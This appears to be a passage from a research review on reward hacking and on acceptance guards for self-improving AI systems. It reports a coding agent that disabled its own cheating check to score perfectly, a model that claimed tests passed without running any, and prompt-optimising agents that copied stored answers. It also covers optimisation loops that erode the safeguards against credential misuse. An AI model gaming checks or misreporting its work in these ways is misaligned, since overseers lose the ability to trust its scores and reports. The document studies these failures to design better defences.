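| Step | Panel, medical, weak judge | Panel, science, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 30.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 35.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
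| 350 | 37.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 400 | 36.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

At this spacing, a strict ratchet on the panel's score would first have rejected a checkpoint at step 300 in both runs with a weak judge. On HealthBench it would have done so at step 250. It would also have raised a false alarm at step 400 in the run with a strong judge, where the score was only levelling off. A tolerance of two points below the best score would have prevented that false alarm, but also every other alarm. The declines were small, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, so the declines may be partly due to chance.

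The panel's score also fell only long after the exploitation began. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel members rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. For the first 250 steps, real improvements outweighed false ones, so the panel's score rose even though much of the new credit was undeserved.

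Common errors included giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, and crediting a claim that the response only implied. The strong and weak judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

### The self-internalization gap

Scoring every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training and the rubrics:

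1. Add the rubric to the model's instructions and have the model write ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to these responses when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average when it sees only the question.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

The gap is normally negative, because the model is less likely to write such responses without the rubric. Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is then −0.4, so each token is typically about two-thirds as likely without the rubric. A gap of zero would mean that the model writes the same way with or without the rubric. With the sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the model's output distributions with and without the rubric.

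This works because the model could already write good responses when it had the rubric. On the panel's scale, the original model scored 75 in medicine and 65 in science with the rubric, compared with 25 and 30 without it. The scores with the rubric stayed high in both runs with a weak judge, so the gap between the scores with and without it measured how far the model was from a good and fairly stable target. Training on a weak judge's errors can raise the reward without bringing the model closer to that target.

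Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap peaked midway through training, so a ratchet on it would have raised the alarm at roughly the same time as the panel, without labels or outside judges. Mahmoud and colleagues used the gap only to find good stopping points in finished runs, so they did not test how reliable it stays when a loop uses it to select updates.

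The gap and the panel both depend on the rubric, so neither is likely to detect harm the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel's three models to compare responses without a rubric. In the medical run with a strong judge, the three models preferred the original model on 78.4% of questions. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8%.

The ratings without a rubric used a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Responses almost tripled in length.

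A guard on the overall rating would have rejected the final model in a run where the rubric-based scores were at or near their peaks. The judges were told to mark down long responses that contain errors when giving this rating, and different instructions might have produced a smaller decline. But the pattern also appeared on HealthBench questions, where the rubric score rose by about ten points while the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

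### A guard that prevented reward hacking

A guard that relies on a single score can sometimes prevent reward hacking. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built MCVL, a guard that uses one learned estimate of the return. They tested it on four small grid-based games and three simulated robots, each with a flaw in its reward. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws, while agents trained with MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

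The underlying learner stores each experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a memory that it trains on. The guard decides which experiences may enter the memory:

1. If the reward is close to what the agent's reward model predicted, store the experience.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
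3. Run both copies and score them with the current estimate of return, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. Store the experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

The estimate adds the predicted rewards over n steps to a learned value, Q, for later rewards: r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ. The predictions r̂ come from the reward model, so a false bonus in the environment does not count unless the reward model has already learned to predict it.

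In one game, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5 points. The agent first practises in a version without the bonus, where it learns that moving the box upward earns reward. When it later finds the bonus, the copy that trains on this experience starts pushing the box down. The estimated reward for that is low, so the guard rejects the experience. In another version, the bonus is at the top, where collecting it does not interfere with the task. The guard then accepts every experience, which shows that it does not reject rewards just because they are surprising.

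Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for each decision. If the estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, then storing an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. With an exact simulation and enough test runs, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q,

where ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward and ε_Q the largest error in the learned value. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which are among the settings they used, errors of 0.01 and 0.5 give an ε of about 0.26. One decision could then cost up to 0.53, on a scale where rewards between −1 and 1 allow a return of at most 20, and such losses can add up over many decisions.

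### Why the estimate works and where it fails

The guard did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning unless its early training data contained no reward hacking. In the box game, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for all ten runs to avoid the exploit. The simulated robots did not need a safe version, because random movements almost never triggered the false bonuses.

The guard also has to predict the effects of training before they occur. Opryshko and colleagues tried a simpler version that compared the agent before and after each training step, and it did not reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its estimate of return already assigned a high value to the exploit. The majority-vote reward failed for a similar reason, since the standard changed along with the model. MCVL makes its forecast before the new experience can affect the estimate.

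These experiments provide less evidence for the guard than the main results suggest. Opryshko and colleagues also trained agents with no guard, on a reward model that they froze after the early training. These agents matched agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The guard made a clear difference in a game called Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut should always carry a penalty but the observed reward applies it only when a supervisor is present. Without the guard, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. The comparison in the seventh task was unfair because the guard had access to an accurate model of the game that the other agents lacked.

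Opryshko and colleagues also tested a penalty on how far the agent's behaviour moves from a safe policy, an approach that Laidlaw and colleagues favour. In one grid game, no penalty strength ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both the safe policy and the hacking policy in any of the ten runs. Good behaviour and hacking both required large changes from the safe policy, so distance could not separate them. The test compared finished policies and did not train new ones under the penalty.

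MCVL becomes less reliable when conditions change. In Absent Supervisor, it missed more of the harmful experiences when the number of supervisors rose from one to ten, even though this changed only what the agent saw. Opening a new route had a similar effect. Most of the tests used the real environment to compare the two copies, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. With MCVL, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

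A more basic problem is that the estimate may already give the exploit a high score. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the race. If a reward model trained on the early data scores boosts highly, the copy that circles will score higher and the guard will accept it. Data without hacking are therefore enough only if the estimate trained on them ranks honest behaviour above the exploit.

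### Choosing the score before the exploit appears

One score is enough when the exploit lowers it, but the developer has to choose that score before seeing the exploit. Checking that each response contains an answer would have stopped the legal model and the model that wrote only an opening sentence. It would probably have missed the majority-vote collapse, because that model still gave an answer to every problem. A minimum length would have caught the one-sentence responses, but not the legal essays or the long medical answers. Accuracy would have exposed the problem in the majority-vote and legal runs, but it could not fall any further on the AIME problems, and it can't be measured on open-ended medical questions because they have no answer key.

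The exploit can also be hard to predict from the task. Tiwari and colleagues trained the same small model on the same problems with two process reward models. With one, the model learned to write elaborate wrong solutions, and with the other it learned to write a single empty sentence. A check for missing answers would have caught the empty sentence, but it could have passed the wrong solutions if each ended with an answer.

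## What acceptance rules let through when a system edits itself

Most of the training runs above had no guard, so their scores show only what a guard would have done. But when a system rewrites its own prompts or code, a score usually decides which versions are kept. Several of these systems have selected versions that scored higher without doing the job better.

### Perfect scores from broken measurements

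The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run meant to correct a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew long, the model sometimes wrote a command and a made-up result as plain text instead of running the command. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

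To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers wherever it recorded a real tool call. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three software tasks and could score up to 2.0, depending on whether the check found any imitation and whether the model used tools throughout.

The run lasted 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, after earlier versions tried fixes such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications. It had been told not to change the markers, but it stopped writing them to its log, so the check found nothing. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. But the agent could still edit the code containing the markers. Shah and Kathrotia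 recommend keeping the grading scripts and the logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach.

The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, and uses the score to decide which ones to modify next, so the agent that did not cheat stayed in the archive. A ratchet would have kept the cheating agent and rejected any later agent that scored below 2.0.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports similar failures from months of running prompt-optimisation loops in production, mostly for reviewing contracts and legal documents. The acceptance rule keeps a new prompt only if its pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as the old prompt's. In early runs, the agents found files left over from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers from them. These runs scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, while the same agent scored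 68.1% in a clean sandbox without file access. Across six sets of cases, runs that used the stored answers always scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

A mistake in the test cases exposed the cheating. One of the 47 cases required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, yet the cheating runs passed it. Wahi now plants such "canary cases" so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The guard therefore catches scores that are too high as well as too low, although an agent that failed the planted case on purpose would escape the upper check.

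Some failures occurred without an agent looking for a shortcut. In another loop, an optimiser adjusting an AI judge to match human ratings of code replaced the judge's whole rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped producing ratings, so the software gave every item a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 is close to a typical human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder rubric. In a third case, a data-loading bug had reversed some labels, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from a prompt to match the reversed labels.

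The acceptance rule also prevented damage. In about fifty rounds it reversed six changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi's figures come from single runs on small sets of cases with one family of models, so they show that these failures happen but are weak evidence of how often.

### How one safeguard hides the loss of another

A clean sandbox or a human reader could expose each of those failures at once. *Masked Erosion*, by So and colleagues, studies a loss that even a direct measurement of harm can miss. A harness often contains several written safeguards against the same harm. As long as one of them works, deleting another has almost no measurable effect, and the paper calls such a deletion masked. A guard on task success then accepts or rejects the deletion based on task success alone. The safeguards can disappear one at a time, with no sign of danger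 until the last effective one is deleted.

Their main environment is AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent runs errands for a user. The agent's notes contain login details for several apps. In some tasks, which serve as traps, the note for the relevant app contains another person's working login, which the task never requires. The starting harness has four safeguards:

- The owner label names the person each note belongs to.
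- The credential check allows a login from the notes only if it matches the user's own.
- The account check tells the agent to confirm whose account it has opened after logging in.
- The caution rule tells the agent to use only the requesting user's credentials.

An automatic audit counts a run as misuse if the agent does anything in the other person's account beyond logging in. So et al. measured the misuse rate for all 16 combinations of safeguards. The table gives the rates for eight of these combinations, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, and for the weaker Qwen3-30B.

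| Safeguards present | Misuse with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| All except the owner label | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13.3% |
| Credential check only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Account check and caution rule | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| Caution rule only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

So and colleagues call a harness protected if its misuse rate is at most 5%. The margin of a harness is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected. If T is the set of safeguards present and h(T′) is the misuse rate with only the safeguards in T′, then

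m(T) = the smallest value of |T \ T′|, over all subsets T′ of T with h(T′) > 0.05,

where |T \ T′| counts the safeguards in T that are missing from T′. With DeepSeek, the full harness has a margin of 2. No single deletion raises misuse above 5%, but deleting both the owner label and the credential check raises it to 5.8%. A harness with only the owner label has a margin of 1, and an unprotected harness has a margin of 0.

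The audit penalizes the account check too heavily, because it counts the lookup that the check tells the agent to perform. If that lookup is not counted, the account check is sufficient on its own and the full harness has a margin of 3. The choice of audit does not change the study's conclusions.

A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. A masked deletion therefore causes new misuse in at most 5% of runs, and a test on four trap tasks has at most a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of revealing any. The measured rate after masked deletions was 1.6%, which four trap tasks would reveal about 6% of the time. Deletions that left the harness unprotected caused new misuse in 42.2% of runs.

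### Loops that delete safeguards

So and colleagues also used OpsSim, a simulated operations service in which an agent clears old cache and lock entries. In its trap tasks, the notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. One of the four safeguards is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting anything.

The experiments covered 411 improvement loops across the two environments, most with eight rounds. In 393 loops, the proposed edit in each round was to delete one of the remaining safeguards, picked at random rather than by a model. This tested how the guard responds to a deletion, but not how often an optimiser would propose one. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely, with instructions to make it cheaper to run.

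In a typical round, the guard ran the current and edited harnesses on the same 40 tasks, about four of which were traps. The study compared ten acceptance rules. The greedy gate accepts an edit if the edited harness solves more tasks than the current one. The paired gate also requires the improvement to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided paired test. Both rules consider only task success, not the misuse audit.

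Their behaviour depends mainly on how large the effect of a deletion is compared with the noise:

z = g√n / σ

Here g is the average change in task success that the deletion causes, n is the number of tasks in the batch, and σ is the standard deviation of the change from task to task. The probabilities of acceptance are approximately

- greedy gate: Φ(z)
- paired gate: Φ(z − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

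If a deletion has no effect on success, z is 0. The greedy gate then accepts it about half the time, or somewhat less because it rejects ties, and the paired gate accepts it about 5% of the time. If z is 3, the greedy gate accepts it 99.9% of the time and the paired gate 91%. Two terms that So and colleagues borrow from population genetics describe these conditions. In drift, z is near zero and whether the gate accepts the deletion depends on noise. In selection, the deletion raises task success, and a gate that rewards success is likely to accept it.

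### When noise decides

With DeepSeek in AppWorld, no deletion had a clear effect on task success. The greedy gate still accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while the paired gate accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. None of the six paired loops did. A third rule, simplified from the one in Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Harness*, splits the batch in two and requires a gain on one half with no loss on the other. It left two of six harnesses unprotected.

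Chance explains most of what the greedy gate accepted. It accepted 63% of masked deletions and 36% of edits that changed nothing. Small gains on the tasks in the batches explain the rest, but those gains did not last. The final greedy harnesses solved 35.8% of ordinary new tasks, while the original solved 40%.

Under these three rules, the loops accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected. The batches for those decisions included 114 trap tasks, but none showed new misuse that could have served as a warning.

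The paired gate protects the safeguards by rejecting nearly every edit, including most modest improvements. It accepts an edit that really raises success by 7.5 points 8% of the time, while the greedy gate accepts such an edit 96% of the time. The paired gate's protection also weakens over many rounds. Using acceptance rates from their simulation, So and colleagues project that a paired loop in AppWorld has a 19% chance of being unprotected after 64 rounds and a 77% chance after 200.

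### When the deletion really helps

Safeguards often take time, so an agent without them can finish more work. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmony Harness* that a harness may raise its pass rate by relaxing a verification step. To create a conflict between safeguards and task completion, So and colleagues gave the OpsSim agent only three steps per task. DeepSeek then completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none.

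A significance test does little to prevent this, because the gain in score is real. For DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was sufficient on its own, and the paired gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it. Loops using this gate ended unprotected in four of six runs with DeepSeek, three of six with Luna and all six with Sol.

So and colleagues wanted to control precisely how much the safeguards reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed. They gave the agent a fourth step, which eliminated the reduction, and then had the owner fail to answer on a chosen share of tasks, so that asking the owner was the only safeguard that lowered completion. The table shows how many of six paired loops ended unprotected at each size of reduction.

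| Cost of the safeguard | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | not run | 0 | not run |
| 3 points | not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | not run |
| 32 points | not run | 4 | not run |

When the protection lowered the score by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it with batches of 20 tasks, and all six lost it with batches of 40. The paired test explains much of this difference. A new harness that loses no tasks needs at least five wins to pass at the 5% level. If deleting the protection fixes 15% of tasks and breaks none, a batch of 20 has five or more wins 17% of the time, and a batch of 40 does 74% of the time.

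The results for 120 tasks support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because those batches repeated tasks from a small pool. Counting each task only once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

A simulation that So and colleagues fixed before the runs had predicted this pattern. It predicted that protection would fail at a loss of 20 points for batches of 20 tasks, 9 points for batches of 40 and 3 points for batches of 120. Their forecasts were less reliable elsewhere. Of 177 registered predictions, 113 held and 49 failed.

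With larger batches, the guard could detect smaller gains in completed tasks, but the score did not count the accidents that the safeguard prevented. A developer who doubled the batch size to reduce noise could therefore lose safeguards that had survived with the smaller batch.

### Testing for misuse directly

An obvious response is to measure harm as well as success. So and colleagues tried this in AppWorld with two stricter versions of the greedy gate. The batch veto rejects an edit if misuse appears on any trap task in the batch where the current harness avoided it. The audit veto runs each new version 120 times on trap tasks and rejects it if misuse exceeds 5% or if any new misuse appears. The table compares six DeepSeek loops under each rule.

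| Rule | Trap runs it checks | Loops unprotected | Average final margin | Final misuse with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Batch veto | about 4 per batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Audit veto | 120 per version | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Paired | none | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The audits stopped the deletion that would have exposed the harness, but not the earlier deletions that led up to it. The batch veto detected new misuse in 14 of the 18 deletions that exposed a harness, but in only two of the 29 masked deletions. Under the audit veto, five of the six final harnesses had a margin of 1, so one more failure would have left them unprotected.

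Overlap between safeguards causes this problem. In a version of OpsSim where exactly one safeguard blocks each kind of trap, the audit veto rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, and every loop kept all its safeguards. The batch veto still failed in five of six loops because its four trap tasks often did not include the kind of trap that the deleted safeguard blocked.

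Subtracting a penalty for misuse from the task score barely helps, because the penalty has no effect when the batch shows no misuse. When So and colleagues recalculated their recorded AppWorld decisions with penalties of different sizes, they found that even with an infinite penalty, the rule would have accepted 56% of masked deletions, compared with 57% under the plain greedy rule.

### What happens when the model changes

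A small margin does no harm while the remaining safeguards work. So and colleagues tested what happens when an operator reuses the harness with another model without repeating the safety tests, as might follow a provider's update or a switch to a cheaper model. They took the final AppWorld harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek and ran them with Qwen3-30B. Harnesses from paired loops misused credentials in 0.4% of runs, while those from greedy, split-batch and veto loops did so in 30%.

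One of these harnesses came from a loop that had checked every trap task in its batches. The guard accepted three deletions in a row without finding new misuse, which left only the credential check. With this harness, DeepSeek misused credentials in 2.5% of runs and Qwen3-30B in 57.5%.

The two models rely on different safeguards. For DeepSeek, either the owner label or the credential check is enough, so a guard that tests only DeepSeek can't distinguish between them. Qwen3-30B relies mainly on the owner label. Final harnesses without the label led to misuse in 89 of 200 runs, compared with 9 of 40 for those with the label alone and 2 of 200 for those with the label and at least one other safeguard. A margin measured on one model is only a rough guide to safety on another.

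Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, but the logs suggest that it was not trying logins at random after running out of ideas. It used up its steps in most runs under every harness, including the original, whereas misuse depended on which safeguards were present. However, the largest effect appeared with this model, which few people would deploy for this job. With Luna and Sol, which can do these tasks, the harnesses from the other loops had a misuse rate only 2.5 points higher than those from paired loops.

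### Edits chosen by a language model

When a language model chose the edits, it usually weakened a safeguard's wording and seldom deleted the safeguard. One rewrite limited the account check to notes whose owner was "uncertain or not clearly you", so the agent checked only when ownership already seemed doubtful. When the account check was the only safeguard, misuse rose from 38% of runs with the original wording to 63% with the new wording.

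The loops accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points on average.

So and colleagues also ran the prompt optimiser GEPA, unmodified, three times on AppWorld, scoring candidates on task success alone. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two turned the template for notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details. With DeepSeek, the rules overrode this instruction and there was no misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses misused credentials in two and five of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original harness.

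Those few events came from two or three tasks per harness, so they do not give a reliable rate. But they show that comparing the safety rules before and after optimisation can miss a dangerous change elsewhere in the text. An AI judge used by So and colleagues looked for weakened safeguards and found every safeguard in both harnesses intact.

The study was not designed to estimate how often ordinary optimisers erode safeguards. It covers two environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards, and the researchers planted most of the deletions. In three other test environments, strong models mostly avoided the harm without help. After the researchers removed a rule that told a retail agent to get confirmation before changing an order or account, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. So and colleagues conclude that masked erosion matters only when the model would not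 avoid the harm unaided, it reliably follows several overlapping safeguards, and a later change makes a lost safeguard necessary.

### Two ways to keep the safeguards

The simpler remedy is to freeze the safety text. After each proposal, the software restores the safeguards to their previous wording and keeps the other edits. In four AppWorld loops where a language model wrote the edits, this preserved every safeguard. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary new tasks, compared with 60% under the greedy gate. Their misuse rate with Qwen3-30B was 1.9%.

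In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six harnesses protected. They completed about 95% of ordinary tasks, while the greedy loops' harnesses completed all of them. But the developer must know which text to freeze, and So and colleagues knew this because they had measured every combination. Unfrozen text can also undermine a frozen rule. In one AppWorld loop, the model left the safeguards unchanged but added a tip against "extra profile/account checks".

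The other remedy is a guard that first applies the greedy rule, then removes one safeguard at a time from the proposed harness and runs each reduced version on 30 trap tasks. It accepts the proposal only if misuse stays at or below 5% in every version. A harness that depends on a single safeguard fails this test, even if it is currently safe.

None of the six AppWorld loops under this rule ended unprotected, and their final harnesses solved about as many ordinary tasks as those from greedy loops. Misuse with Qwen3-30B was 4%, compared with 21% under the audit veto, which used a similar amount of testing. The removal tests took 1,228 runs across the six loops. When So and colleagues ran the tests with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the guard accepted no deletions, and the final harnesses had no misuse with either model.

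This rule reduces task completion much more when safeguards conflict with the work. In OpsSim with three steps, it kept three safeguards in place, but its final harnesses completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% for the greedy loops.

Small tests can also give wrong results. A reduced version with a true misuse rate of 10% has an 18% chance of passing by showing at most one case in 30 runs. Because the rule removes whole safeguards, it can miss gradual changes to their wording. In all three loops where a language model wrote the edits, the guard allowed the model to weaken the credential check.

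## Guards on several scores: rules and what they can certify

The veto rules that So and colleagues tested use a misuse rate as well as task success. A guard can combine scores in several ways, and the choice determines which losses it allows. In the four rules below, a higher score is better.

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results, and applies a floor or ratchet to the total.
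- An all-must-hold rule, which is a multi-score guard in the strict sense, gives each score its own floor or ratchet and accepts an update only if it meets every one.
- A gap limit accepts an update only if one score exceeds another by no more than a fixed amount.
- A correlation watch follows two scores over several versions and raises an alarm when they stop rising and falling together.

The table applies these rules to four updates of a coding model that starts at 0.70 on both visible and hidden tests. The weighted sum gives the visible tests three quarters of the weight, and the gap limit is 0.20. The correlation compares only the old and new versions, so it is +1 if both scores move in the same direction and −1 if they move in opposite directions.

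| Update | Visible | Hidden | Weighted sum | All must hold | Gap limit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bug fix | 0.80 | 0.80 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Special-casing 10% of tasks | 0.73 | 0.64 | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| New bug in many features | 0.40 | 0.40 | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| Rewrite that generalises better | 0.68 | 0.80 | accept | reject | accept | reject |

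A weighted sum is still a single score, so a gain on one part can offset a loss on another. If the visible tests have weight w, special-casing a share p of tasks changes the total by (0.9w − 0.6)p. A ratchet on the total therefore accepts special-casing whenever w is at least two thirds. The all-must-hold rule blocks these trades, but it also blocks good ones, such as the rewrite that loses two points on the visible tests and gains ten on the hidden ones.

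A gap limit restricts only the difference between the two scores, not how low they can fall. It accepts the new bug because both scores fall together. It would also accept the last program Moser and colleagues constructed, which had lost half its successes but whose two scores were equal. In the special-casing example the gap is 0.9p, so a limit of 0.20 stops the exploit at p = 0.22, when the hidden score has already fallen to 0.57. A gap limit should therefore be combined with a floor.

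Correlation ignores the size of changes as well as the level of the scores. If the visible score rises by ten points while the hidden score rises by a tenth of a point, the two still move together. A guard that watches correlation can also react late, because old progress stays in the record. For example, a model might improve from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 on both sets of tests without special-casing, then special-case 10% and later 20% of its tasks. The correlation between its scores is still +0.66 over all five versions, but −1 over the last three. A short window reacts sooner, but with so few versions, noise alone can easily reverse the sign.

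### A gap limit between two parsers

*SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write more grammatical Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and checks them with a gap limit. The model writes several continuations of a prompt, and a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, helps to score them. Training then makes the higher-scoring continuations more likely. A second parser, Stanza, was trained on different data and is not used in the reward.

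The gap is the share of generated sentences that the reward parser accepts, minus Stanza's average quality score on the same prompts. If the parser accepts 95% of the sentences and Stanza's average score is 0.70, for example, the gap is 0.25. The guard flags a model for reward hacking if any one of these is true: the gap is above 0.20, the variety of the model's vocabulary drops by more than 0.10, or more than 15% of its four-word sequences are repeated.

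The gap is the difference between two scores that measure slightly different things. Stanza's quality score is 0.6c + 0.4d, where c is the share of sentences it parses as valid and d measures how deeply their grammar is nested, from 0 to 1. If both parsers accept every sentence and d is 0.6, the quality score is 0.84 and the gap is 0.16, so the gap can use up most of the allowance even when the parsers agree completely.

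In Danish, the full method stayed within the limit, while several weakened versions exceeded it. The full method raised the reward parser's success rate from 69% to 96.9% over four rounds, and the gap never exceeded 0.15. Without the reward for varied vocabulary, success was similar but the gap reached 0.22. Two other changes to the reward gave gaps of 0.27 and 0.29.

The limit can miss a rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. Removing the vocabulary reward also raised perplexity from 19.8 to 32.5. Another variant, which trained on pairs of continuations with nearly equal rewards instead of discarding them, had a perplexity of 32.7, but its gap of 0.09 was within the limit. Two parsers can therefore agree that sentences are grammatical while the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

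The limit did not work for Icelandic because the original model already had a gap of 0.465 before training. The Icelandic version of Stanza was trained on historical texts and gives modern sentences low scores. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues therefore switched to a rule based on the direction of change, which flags a model if its success rate rises on the reward parser and falls below the original model's on Stanza. For any model whose reward has improved, this rule makes the original model's Stanza score the minimum.

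The new rule flagged two competing training methods. One gained 12.3 points on the reward parser and lost 4.0 on Stanza. The other lost only 1.0 point on Stanza, which is four prompts out of 400 and could easily be noise. A second round of *SAGA* itself scored 85.4% on the reward parser and 72.0% on Stanza, compared with 70.4% and 75.8% for the original model, so by that comparison the rule should have flagged it. But both scores had fallen since the first round, and the researchers did not flag it. As with a tolerance, the result depends on which earlier version the rule compares against.

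### When guarding every score protects the goal

An all-must-hold rule is the strictest of the four, so it offers the best chance of a guarantee. In the special-casing example, a floor on the hidden tests with a tolerance of 0.05 requires 0.7 − 0.6p ≥ 0.65. This limits the exploit to p = 0.083, where the visible score is 0.725.

Now suppose the model finds another way to write code. This code passes all the visible tests and 80% of the hidden ones, but it doesn't check user input, so its security review score drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Both test scores rise, so the guard will accept each step even with zero tolerance, and the model can end up using this insecure style on every task.

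The table adds the security scores and assumes that the true objective is the average of the hidden-test and security scores.

| Behaviour | Visible | Hidden | Security | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Special-cased | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Insecure | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An exact condition determines which sets of scores rule out such updates. Let S₁, …, Sₖ be the guarded scores and J the true objective, each of them the expected return under some reward function. Over all stochastic policies, the following two statements are equivalent:

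- Any change of policy that lowers none of the guarded scores also does not lower J.
- J = w₁S₁ + … + wₖSₖ + c, where c is a constant and no weight is negative.

This report derives its proof for guards from Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) had already proved the general theorem for any set of functions whose joint values form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible.

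One direction is immediate. If J is such a sum and no score falls, no term of the sum falls, so J cannot fall either. The other direction takes four steps:

1. Each expected return is a weighted sum of a policy's occupancy measure, its discounted count of visits to each state and action. Write R for the list of weights that gives J, and Rᵢ for the list that gives Sᵢ. If a policy change moves the occupancy measure by d, then J changes by R·d and Sᵢ changes by Rᵢ·d.
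2. For any two policies and any proportion, some policy has exactly the mixture of their occupancy measures. A fraction of a possible move is therefore also a possible move. So is half the sum of two possible moves, because it leads from the average of their starting points to the average of their end points. Every direction that combines possible moves is then itself possible, if the step is small enough.
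3. Suppose that no policy change lowers J without lowering a guarded score. By step 2, no direction d among these combinations has Rᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every i and R·d < 0.
4. Farkas' lemma states that either such a direction exists or R is a sum of the Rᵢ with non-negative weights, at least as far as possible moves are concerned. Since no such direction exists, the weights do. Every change in J then equals the same weighted sum of changes in the scores, so J itself equals that sum plus a constant.

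The coding example fails this condition. In each row of the table, the true objective equals 1.5 minus the visible score, and the same holds for any mixture of the three behaviours. No other combination of visible and hidden scores reproduces the true objective, so the weight on the visible tests must be −1. Any rise in the visible score that a guard allows therefore comes with an equal fall in the true objective. If the guard also uses the security score, the weights become 0 for visible tests and one half each for hidden tests and security. No weight is negative, so an update that lowers none of the three scores cannot lower the true objective.

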